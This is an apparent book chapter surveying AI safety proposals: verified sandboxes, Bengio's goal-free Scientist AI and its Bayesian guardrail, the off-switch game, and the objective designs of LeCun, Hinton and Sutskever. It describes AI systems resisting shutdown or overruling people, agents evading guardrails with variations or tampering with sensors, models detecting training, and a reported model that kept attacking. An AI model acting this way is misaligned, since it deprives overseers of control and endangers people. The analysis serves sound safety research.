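For decades, the main practical objection to proofs was the amount of work they required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models then began to help. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at Galois, a verification company, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human to manage the project.

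In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. One of the libraries is for RISC-V chips, and its proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

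Tegmark and Omohundro had identified writing the code and proving it correct as the two hard steps, and predicted that AI would make them routine. The project is strong evidence that they were right about a useful class of software. It also matters for containment, because sandboxes are software, and exploiting memory errors is a common way to break out of a program's limits. Developers could now verify far more of a sandbox than before.

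But a program can be free of memory errors and still do something terrible. The proofs also cover ordinary code, not the neural network that wrote the proofs, so they don't show what Claude will do when it works as an agent. They also would not have prevented Anthropic's own break-ins, in which someone had left an internet connection open by mistake. A proof could catch that kind of mistake only if it covered the computer network's settings as well as its software.

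As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to check that it is complete. This gives a persuasive system another way to mislead people, since it could recommend a specification that omits the case it means to exploit. The checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems criticise proposed specifications and find situations where two specifications give different results. People could then judge a concrete case, such as a patient for whom 10 units is too much, without relying on the system's general assurance that the specification is safe.

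## Building AI that predicts but has no goals

A persuasive AI system would recommend a flawed specification to the people overseeing it only if something in the system favoured that result. Bengio wants to build a system that has no such preference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and estimate how likely things are, but would have no goals of its own. It is named after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it. The proposal is the different way of training AI that Bengio called for after the 2026 break-ins.

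### What an agent needs

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, *affordances* (actions it can take) and *goal-directedness* (preferring some outcomes to others) to be dangerous. A completely paralysed person may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that only learns to label photographs accurately is not.

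They argue that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. They restrict both goals and actions because agency comes in degrees and a single safeguard might fail.

Reporting a probability can still influence events. If a trusted system forecasts that a candidate will win an election, the forecast may sway enough voters to come true, and so might a forecast that the candidate will lose. Since either forecast could prove accurate, a hidden preference could decide which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the system how likely the candidate would be to win if nobody saw the forecast, a question with only one correct answer. A second copy of the system could then estimate whether publishing that answer would do harm.

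Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. An agent needs some lasting record of its goal to pursue it. A system that remembers nothing can hardly break down its operators' resistance gradually over many conversations. A question might still contain clues about the system's own situation, so Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving any mention of the system out of the questions.

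### How it would answer a question

Scientist AI would have two parts. A *world model* would generate theories about what caused the observations and give each theory a weight. An *inference machine* would combine the theories to estimate the probability of any proposed answer to a question.

The weights follow Bayes' rule. A theory's weight is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of the observations if the theory were true. Simpler theories have higher priors, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

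Suppose two equally good theories explain some laboratory results, but only one implies that a drug is poisonous. Ordinary training can leave a neural network relying entirely on the other theory, and the network may confidently call the drug safe. Scientist AI would keep both theories, and its answer would reflect the chance that the drug is poisonous.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Google DeepMind's Go program became better than any human by training on games it generated from the rules. Similarly, the world model could generate practice questions for the inference machine, which could keep improving with more computing power even if nobody collected more data.

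### Separating facts from claims

A language model learns from whatever people wrote, including lies, mistakes and boasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the data before training, a step it calls contextualisation. If a Flat Earth Society web page says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the rewritten data would record only that the society said so in 2025. The predictor, Scientist AI, would estimate separately whether the claim is true. It would treat a person's statement of a goal as something to explain, so it should not pick up the goal by imitation.

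The article sets out requirements for contextualisation but does not provide a finished algorithm. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all text consists of claims, so the system would rarely see a confirmed fact about, say, someone's motives. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system would still learn to estimate such facts, because one underlying truth can explain what many sources say. They acknowledge that this assumption needs testing.

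They also require that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The developers would train on a fixed set of data and score only how well the predictor accounts for it. This rules out reinforcement learning from results in the world. Developers also could not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that might favour a version whose forecasts made the world more predictable. They could still add the results to the training data for a later system.

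### Science, safety research and guardrails

Scientist AI would propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between its leading theories. People or other machines would have to run these experiments and add the results to the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this approach makes agents unnecessary for much of science.

A predictor without goals could also help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An agent with hidden goals might give them code with a back door they could not detect. A predictor would be safer to consult, provided it really had no stake in the result.

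The remaining use, which LawZero plans to pursue first, is as a guardrail on other AI systems. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch, and treats the predictor as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

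Some evidence supports separating the judge from the agent. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it could answer, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person. A guardrail that checked the answer to that question before each action might have blocked many of those attacks. But an ordinary model may learn to give whatever answers let the work continue, which is why Bengio wants a judge without goals.

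In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing language model as the guardrail. They would train the full version from scratch so that it did not start out imitating people. They say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent could get around it.

### Which theories should count

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how to judge whether an action is dangerous using several theories of the world, when one is correct but nobody knows which. If the theories' predictions are averaged, the correct theory may be outweighed. Always using the highest predicted risk ensures that the danger is never underestimated, but then a single far-fetched theory can block any action. The practical problem is deciding which theories to include.

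Suppose an agent proposes an update to the software that runs a city's water pumps, and the guardrail has three theories about what the update will do.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the update is routine | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B: it conflicts slightly with older pumps | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| C: it shuts the pumps down | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

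The weighted average is the sum of the last column, 0.0357. If the city's limit is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the update, but one that uses the highest chance of harm under any still-plausible theory blocks it, because that chance is 0.6 under theory C.

That assumes theory C is plausible. In the 2024 article, a number α between 0 and 1 settles this. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then takes the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept:

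- Theory A always counts, because it is ranked first.
- Theory B counts if α is at most 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.263.
- Theory C counts if α is at most 0.05 ÷ 1, or 0.05.

With α at 0.06, the guardrail excludes theory C, estimates the risk at 0.02 and allows the update. With α at 0.05 and the same evidence and city limit, it estimates the risk at 0.6 and blocks the update.

Blocking is not always safe either. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update repairs, leaving the old software in place may be more dangerous than installing the update. The guardrail in the 2026 article compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, but Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice and say that other cases need separate analysis.

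### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main result of the 2024 article shows how small α has to be. Let *p* be the prior weight of the true theory and *δ* the chance of failure the operator will accept. If α is less than *δ* × *p*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory always remains among those that count. Then, whatever the agent proposes, the true chance of harm is no higher than the guardrail's estimate.

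The proof works because the true theory generated the observations, so they are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below *δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. For example, if the weight starts at 0.01, the chance that it ever drops below 0.0005 is at most 5%, so an α just under 0.0005 will keep the theory in the set with at least 95% probability.

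The result assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the guardrail calculates every weight and probability exactly, and that someone has specified what counts as harm. The observations need not be independent, which is useful because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations, which needs no α. In that version, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm (theory C in the water example). After enough observations, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not establish how many are needed.

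The general result has a serious practical problem. If each bit of description halves a theory's prior, a theory that takes just 100 bits to write down starts with a prior of about one in a million trillion trillion, and a realistic theory of the world would be far longer. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to set α lower still. The guardrail would then have to consider theories so far-fetched that at least one would probably predict harm from almost any action. In practice, the operator would choose a larger α and give up the guarantee.

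### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns is a theory. An agent pulls up to 25 levers, favouring those it expects to pay well and learning about the pattern as it goes. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a certain amount. The setup imitates a business in which profit and safety conflict.

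They ran 10,000 rounds with each guardrail. One guardrail was given the true pattern, which would normally be unknown, and at strict limits it prevented nearly all explosions. At a limit of 0.1 it still allowed many, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A limit that seems safe for a single action may therefore be far too loose for an agent that takes thousands.

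The weighted-average guardrail allowed no explosions at strict limits but many at looser ones. The rule based on plausible theories was extremely sensitive to α. When α was very low, it rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were common when α was near 1, because the rule rejected almost nothing. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer this rule to the simpler weighted average.

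With 1,024 equally likely patterns, a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005. At larger values, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of pulls that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Most of its successes came from less dangerous pulls, where they mattered less.

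All of this took place in a small world where the computer could work through every theory. The agent also did not try to fool the guardrail.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

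In late November 2026, LawZero's list of research contained no test of a working Scientist AI, only theory, an overview of the design and an experiment on other organisations' models. Nobody outside LawZero can therefore say how accurately it would predict, how many harmful actions it would block or how many useful ones it would block by mistake. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

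In the experiment on existing models, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while the models processed one sentence of a text, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. One of the disturbances was dropout, a method some developers use during training that temporarily switches off parts of a network. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently during training. This is a reason to worry about today's models, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would work.

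### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could use Scientist AI to build an agent with a goal, without changing Scientist AI itself. A short program could query it for the command a skilled intruder would most probably run next on a particular network, run that command, add the result to the query and repeat. The program would supply the goal and the memory, which the predictor would still lack. A better predictor would make the agent more dangerous.

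Bengio and colleagues describe almost exactly this loop. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withholding any answer that looks too dangerous. In the example, this guardrail should refuse to help once it recognises a break-in. It would work against a customer who can reach the system only through a company's servers, but someone with their own copy can remove it. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for security, laws and treaties.

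Users might also create an agent by accident. If they ask for a plan that achieves some goal, the most probable successful plan may include gaining resources or avoiding interference, since these help with many goals. Scientist AI would have no goal of surviving, but it could still recommend a plan in which another system survives. The formal safety argument from 2026 covers only the predictor, not agents that people build around it.

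Removing goals from the predictor would still be valuable. If this worked, the predictor would not try on its own to escape or deceive people, so an accidental takeover would be less likely. Removing goals would not stop people from deliberately misusing the predictor or building badly designed programs around it.

### Competing with agents

Companies can charge more for an agent that completes a whole task than for a system that only gives advice. Bengio and colleagues recognise that competition between companies and countries favours autonomous systems. They hope that if safer AI can provide many of the same benefits, governments will find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous kind. Their hope depends on Scientist AI being good enough to compete, which LawZero has yet to demonstrate.

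Using it as a guardrail avoids some of this competition, because a company could keep its agents and pay for the guardrail to check them. That could appeal to a company whose agents might otherwise delete its customers' records. But a guardrail at least as capable as the agent could add considerable expense and delay, and it would sometimes block useful work. A company in a hurry could raise the limit or switch the guardrail off.

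### Theories the system never finds

Even with a complete list of theories, Scientist AI could not do the calculations exactly. Estimating how likely grass is to be wet after rain is fairly easy. But to estimate from wet grass whether it has rained, the system has to consider sprinklers, melting snow and every other possible cause, in every combination. Realistic questions involve far too many combinations to check.

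Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a neural network to approximate the answers. They point to existing training methods that give a perfect score only when the network's probabilities are correct, so more computing power should bring its answers closer to the right ones. In the meantime, the system could estimate its own error and use a stricter limit when the estimated error was large. But researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular subjects, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

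An estimate of error does not help much if the system has missed a theory altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which measures the height of each place visited but cannot show whether there is a higher peak elsewhere. Starting from theories scientists have already proposed would help, but would not reveal a danger nobody has thought of.

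This matters most for the cautious guardrail. If it never finds theory C in the water example, the weights of the other two theories rise to about 0.74 and 0.26, the average risk falls to 0.006, and the risk under the worse of the two is only 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, the guardrail would approve the update for any value of α, and its answer would not show that a theory was missing.

### Agents inside the predictor

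A system that predicts people has to represent their plans and deceptions. In 2016, Christiano raised the worry that one of the system's theories might contain an agent whose hidden aim affects the predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden aim would make the theory longer, which would sharply lower its prior probability, and that working out the agent's schemes would use computing power the system needs for accurate predictions. This reply is weaker if the theory already needs a detailed model of human planning, because adding an aim to that model might take few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

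A hidden agent could also form in the network's weights during training. The 2026 article addresses this with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all the possible networks, as they are before training, were sorted into groups with similar scores, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* would be the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

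Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor would cause the kind of harm they consider only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. Random errors would almost never be coordinated in this way. They argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimates of *R* and *C*. Measuring them would be very hard because untrained networks almost never predict well, so researchers could not collect a sample of good ones to compare with a trained predictor.

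The article also shows how this kind of training could rule out particular hidden goals. In one example, published predictions help move a point left or right along a line. Left and right are interchangeable, so a predictor that meets the strict mathematical form of consequence-invariance cannot steer the point to a place on the right without pulling equally towards the matching place on the left. But it could still hold the point in the centre, so the symmetry does not rule out every goal.

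Bengio and colleagues would also have the system state the reasons behind its predictions in ordinary language and check how well those reasons fit together, which could expose a hidden agent. They concede the network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

### Who decides what counts as harm

A guardrail, like a proof, needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues would let people write that definition in ordinary language. Scientist AI would keep several interpretations of it, just as it keeps several theories of the world, and could block any action that at least one plausible interpretation forbids. If the rule for the water system is "do not harm residents", one interpretation might cover only illness, while another might also cover an hour without water. But the operator again has to decide which interpretations are plausible. If the operator accepts too many, the guardrail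 would block even the brief shutoffs needed to repair pipes.

They admit that a definition strong enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They reply that the definition does not have to be that strong, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Training would not reward the predictor for satisfying it, so the predictor would have no reason to look for loopholes.

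Even if the guardrail has no goals, the agent it checks might. If the agent can propose thousands of variations on a blocked action, it may find one whose danger the guardrail underestimates. If developers also train the agent to get its proposals approved, it may get better at finding such variations. The 2024 article lists this as an unsolved problem.

An agent could also tamper with the evidence of harm. Suppose a sensor records whether a city's water is safe. One theory predicts whether the water is poisonous, and another predicts whether the sensor will report that it is. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit its data equally well, so the data can't show which describes real harm. After someone disables the sensor, the data will fit the wrong theory better. With a low enough α, the cautious guardrail would probably still include both theories when an agent first proposed disabling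 the sensor, and could block the proposal. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works only if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

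## Giving AI objectives that keep people safe

Several of AI's creators want safety to come from a system's own aims as well as from guardrails, because guardrails can only block the actions an agent proposes. A capable agent may keep trying variations of a blocked action until one gets through, but an agent that preferred to stay under human control would have no reason to try.

At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Hinton argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Russell is more hopeful about control, but *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, warns that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than beating Google DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go.

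Scientist AI would have no goals. Russell, LeCun, Hinton and Sutskever would instead give the system goals that make it safe.

| Proposed by | What the system would pursue | Where the aim would come from | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Whatever people prefer | The system learns it from what people do | Works in a building game |
| LeCun | A task that people set, within fixed limits | Engineers write the limits into the system | Exists for the predictive part, not for a general limit on harm |
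| Hinton | People's well-being | Something like a mother's instincts | None |
| Sutskever | The well-being of all sentient life | Possibly empathy | None |

### Russell's uncertain machines

Designers usually give a machine an objective that it treats as settled. This makes staying switched on an instrumental goal, because the machine can't achieve its objective once it is switched off. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee.

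Russell would build machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Researchers call this an assistance game. The person and the machine have the same goal, a good outcome for the person, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. If a robot fetching her coffee reaches for a colleague's cup and she stops it, the robot gets evidence that she cares about more than getting coffee quickly.

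In an assistance game, the machine can keep learning about the person while it works and ask a question when the answer is likely to help. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), advocates consider this an advantage over Christiano's method of training on human ratings.

Assistance games were long too complicated to solve except in tiny examples. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first method that scales up. The method trained an assistant to help people in Minecraft, a block-building video game, where the person might have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to help without knowing the goal in advance, but it reveals little about shutdown, since a Minecraft assistant has hardly anything to gain by resisting being turned off.

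The theory also assumes that the machine already aims to serve the person's preferences, whatever they turn out to be. Under Russell's approach, designers don't have to write down everything people want, but they still have to give the machine that aim, and a machine that aims for people's approval instead could look much the same in training.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple game to work out when a machine of Russell's kind would let a person switch it off. The machine can take some action without permission, disabling its off switch if necessary; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Only the person knows how good the action would be for her.

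Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

- Acting without permission is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the person always judges correctly, because she allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad.

The machine does best by waiting, so it has a reason to keep its off switch working. It needs no separate instruction to obey.

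Waiting is worth more because the person's decision carries information. When a person who judges correctly switches the machine off, that shows the action was bad. If lightning instead switched the machine off 20% of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the machine would do better to avoid the lightning and act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives. Its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of the expected gain from good outcomes (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected loss from bad ones (here 0.2 × 20 = 4), so in this case it is 4. The advantage is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

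### Fallible people and overconfident machines

Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This equals 4, the value of acting without permission, when *e* is one third. If the person errs more than a third of the time, the machine stops deferring to her, even though its only aim is still to help her.

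Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to have a big red off switch that the toddler could press. But the same reasoning applies to adults if the machine estimates that they have poor judgment, and that estimate may be wrong.

How reliable the person has to be also depends on how confident the machine is in its own plan. The table shows the reliability needed as that confidence rises, with the payoffs unchanged.

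| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being good, but the machine estimates 99%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The true value of waiting is 6.8, and the true value of acting is only 4. Because the machine is overconfident, it calculates that waiting is worth about 8.9 and acting 9.7, so it acts and overrules a person who is usually right.

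A machine can also become less deferential as it improves. A more capable system may predict what people want more accurately and detect more of their mistakes, and both give it less reason to defer to them. Losing the off switch matters less if the system's confidence is justified, but people would have no easy way to tell whether it is, and they need the switch most when the confidence is misplaced. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

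Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from. Asking also takes up people's time, which the game leaves out. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day can't wait for approval of each one, so its developers would have to decide which actions are important enough to require it.

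### Objections to the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the machine in their game can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision about the switch. If it has other sources, such as her emails, it may do better to disable the switch, read the emails, and then decide. The game also covers only a single decision, whereas a real system makes many.

The 2016 article assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and that the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the machine would do under any pattern of beliefs and errors. The assumption about human error seems especially doubtful for advanced AI, because people's judgment may be worst when a plan is unfamiliar and the stakes are high.

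*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. Suppose a machine detects that a water main is about to burst and wants to close it, but can't show the operator why. The operator, judging sensibly from what she can see, would refuse. A machine that shares her goals would do better to act without asking. So a machine may not defer to a person even when it is well aligned and she is perfectly rational, and the operator can't tell whether the machine has detected a real fault or imagined one. The paper also cites work showing that, in assistance games, a machine may have a reason to tamper with what the person observes.

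Other researchers have tried, without relying on uncertainty, to make AI *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a machine's goals so that it would not resist shutdown. At best, the machine became indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks the machine's aims strictly, so that no amount of success at its task can make up for a broken off switch. This avoids the calculation that leads machines to stop deferring to people in the examples above, but developers would still have to get a neural network to adopt the ranking.

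Christiano's suggestion is closer to how companies already train models. They could reward a model for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, hoping to produce a stable habit. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, accepts that this might work. But the habit might not last in situations unlike those in training. Anthropic's experiment with models that had learned to cheat is discouraging, because safety training fixed their behaviour in conversation but not when they worked as agents.

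### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun would have engineers write the safety limits down instead of leaving the machine to learn them. He calls his design objective-driven AI, and LeCun (2024) promised an audience at Harvard systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". The design has four main parts:

- A *world model* predicts how an imagined action would change the state of the world.
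- A *task cost* measures how far a predicted state is from what the user asked for.
- *Guardrail costs* measure how badly a plan would break the safety limits. Engineers fix these costs, and the system cannot change them.
- A *planner* searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee across a room where a child is playing. The direct route takes 10 seconds and a detour takes 16. The robot picks the route with the lower penalty, which in this invented example is the time in seconds plus 500 times the probability of hitting the child. If its world model predicts a 2% chance of a collision on the direct route and none on the detour, the direct route's penalty is 10 + 10 = 20 and the detour's is 16, so the robot takes the detour.

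LeCun thinks this kind of planning would handle new situations better than language models do. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he explains that developers can fine-tune a language model on common questions, but there are infinitely many others, and the model may produce nonsense when asked one of them. A guardrail cost would apply to every plan the robot evaluates, including plans for situations that never came up in training.

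The design also helps with misalignment, because people could read its task and guardrail objectives, which they can't do with a language model's goals. But a planner that searches for the best way to meet its objectives is the sort of goal-pursuing system that worries Bengio, so the objectives have to be right.

The predictions also have to be right. If the world model estimates a 1% chance of a collision when the real chance is 2%, the robot calculates a total of only 15 for the direct route and takes it. The guardrail works as designed but relies on a bad prediction. Engineers could raise the penalty from 500 to 5,000, but the robot would then take long detours to avoid tiny risks.

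### Whether a fixed cost can express "do no harm"

A program can calculate whether a predicted position puts a blade within 30 centimetres of a hand, so a hard-coded penalty can enforce that limit. "Do no harm" has no such formula, and a list of particular harms would leave gaps, as a list of banned pathogens does. Engineers could instead train a network to recognise harm, but the guardrail would then depend on another network that nobody fully understands. Because the planner searches for plans with low penalties, it would tend to find those that this network wrongly scores as harmless.

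LeCun's world model makes this harder in one respect. To make prediction possible, it learns an abstract description that leaves out whatever it can't predict, much as the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature leaves out individual molecules. But a guardrail cost calculated from the description can't penalise something the description omits. If the description leaves out faint cracks in a ladder, for example, no guardrail cost will stop the robot from sending someone up it.

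The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a broader objection. Its main target is a plan by Sutton and David Silver, another leading researcher in reinforcement learning, who treat making AI follow commands or care about human welfare as a problem they already know how to solve in outline. The essay also recalls an earlier one by the same writer, which argued that LeCun's design leaves alignment unsolved. The objection to Sutton and Silver applies to LeCun too, unless he can explain where the guardrail costs for such broad aims would come from.

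There is little experimental evidence for or against guardrail objectives. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun presented world models as crucial for AI that can act safely. In a statement of its aims reproduced by Conffab, AMI Labs promises reliable, controllable and safe systems for industry, robotics and healthcare, but gives no test results. The company does not appear to have published any test of guardrail objectives under pressure, such as when a planner actively finds ways around them.

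Industrial control is a sensible place to start, because a factory's engineers can list most of the serious dangers and measure them. Success there would support LeCun's claim about machines with a limited job, but it would be much weaker evidence about a general assistant, which could do harm in ways that no sensor measures.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

LeCun told Manyika that even if AI systems become better than people at solving problems, "we will still be their boss". Hinton expects the opposite, and wants developers to prepare for it by giving AI what he calls maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said of the future, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). The only example he can cite of a more intelligent being under the sway of a less intelligent one is a mother with her baby.

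Russell's machine defers to people because it is unsure what they want, whereas Hinton's would look after them even when it was certain that they were wrong. Hinton's machine would therefore still protect people if, compared with it, they became like the toddler in the self-driving car. The off-switch game gives a machine no reason to defer in that case.

People would have to give up much of their control in return. Hinton says he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). A mother responds to her baby's cries, but she doesn't let the baby decide where the family lives, and good parents sometimes overrule their children for the children's own good. Hinton seems to accept this, since Ma reports him saying that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside if its mission required it. By the definition used for loss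 of control, his proposal would not prevent people from losing control, but it would make the loss survivable.

The analogy has problems of its own. In *Mommy Issues*, Harrison Dupré asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Some mothers neglect or harm their children, and most of the others have help from relatives, friends and the law. Hinton could reply that his point requires only that many people reliably care for someone weaker, whatever the cause. But that shows only that such care is possible in humans, who share with their babies a long evolutionary history that AI systems lack.

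Hinton has also said he doesn't know how to build these instincts technically. Rewarding a model for behaving like a caring parent might teach it only to appear caring.

### Sutskever's care for sentient life

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligent AI that is safe. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed building AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning every being that can feel, not only humans.

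He thinks this might be easier than getting AI to care only about people, because he expects the AI to be sentient itself. He argues that humans understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because that is the most efficient method, and that this leads to empathy. That would explain why people often feel for animals. An AI that used the same parts of its network to model itself and other beings might also come to care about them.

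The argument has a gap, because it is possible to understand someone's feelings very well without caring about them, as a torturer or a swindler may. Sutskever's mechanism might give a system that understanding, but something else would have to determine what the system does with it.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. If there were 8 trillion of them and 8 billion people, people would be about one in a thousand, and a system that cared equally about everyone might sacrifice human interests to those of machines. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion, but suggested putting it on a short list of ideas that companies could use. He said "we might not like the results" if a powerful enough system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't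 sure how to impose one.

Sutskever has no training method, and his account of evolution shows how hard it may be to find one. He finds it easy to see how genes could make people like certain smells, because a smell is a chemical that a sensor can detect. But people also care strongly about their standing with others, which no sensor detects and the brain has to work out from many clues. Sutskever says he knows of no good explanation of how evolution made people care about it.

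He once considered whether genes might specify a location in the brain and make people care about whatever the neurons there represent. He now rejects this idea because some people who lost half their brain in childhood develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Hinton's proposal faces the same puzzle. Evolution shows that brains can be reliably made to care about high-level things, but nobody knows how to copy the process into a neural network.

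Sutskever suspects that the underlying problem is generalisation, or how well a system applies what it has learned to new situations. A model may learn human values in training and then misapply them in unfamiliar situations. People seem to generalise much better, and if researchers understood why, alignment might become easier. Safe Superintelligence is investigating ideas about this, but he described the research only as promising. He also suggested that the answer may be to avoid building a reinforcement-learning agent in the usual sense, which brings him closer to Bengio.

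### Suleyman's limits on autonomy and domain

Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft's AI division, doesn't want to depend on a machine's good motives. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he asks how anyone will contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. By containing the system he means securing and controlling it, and by aligning it he means making it care enough about people not to harm them.

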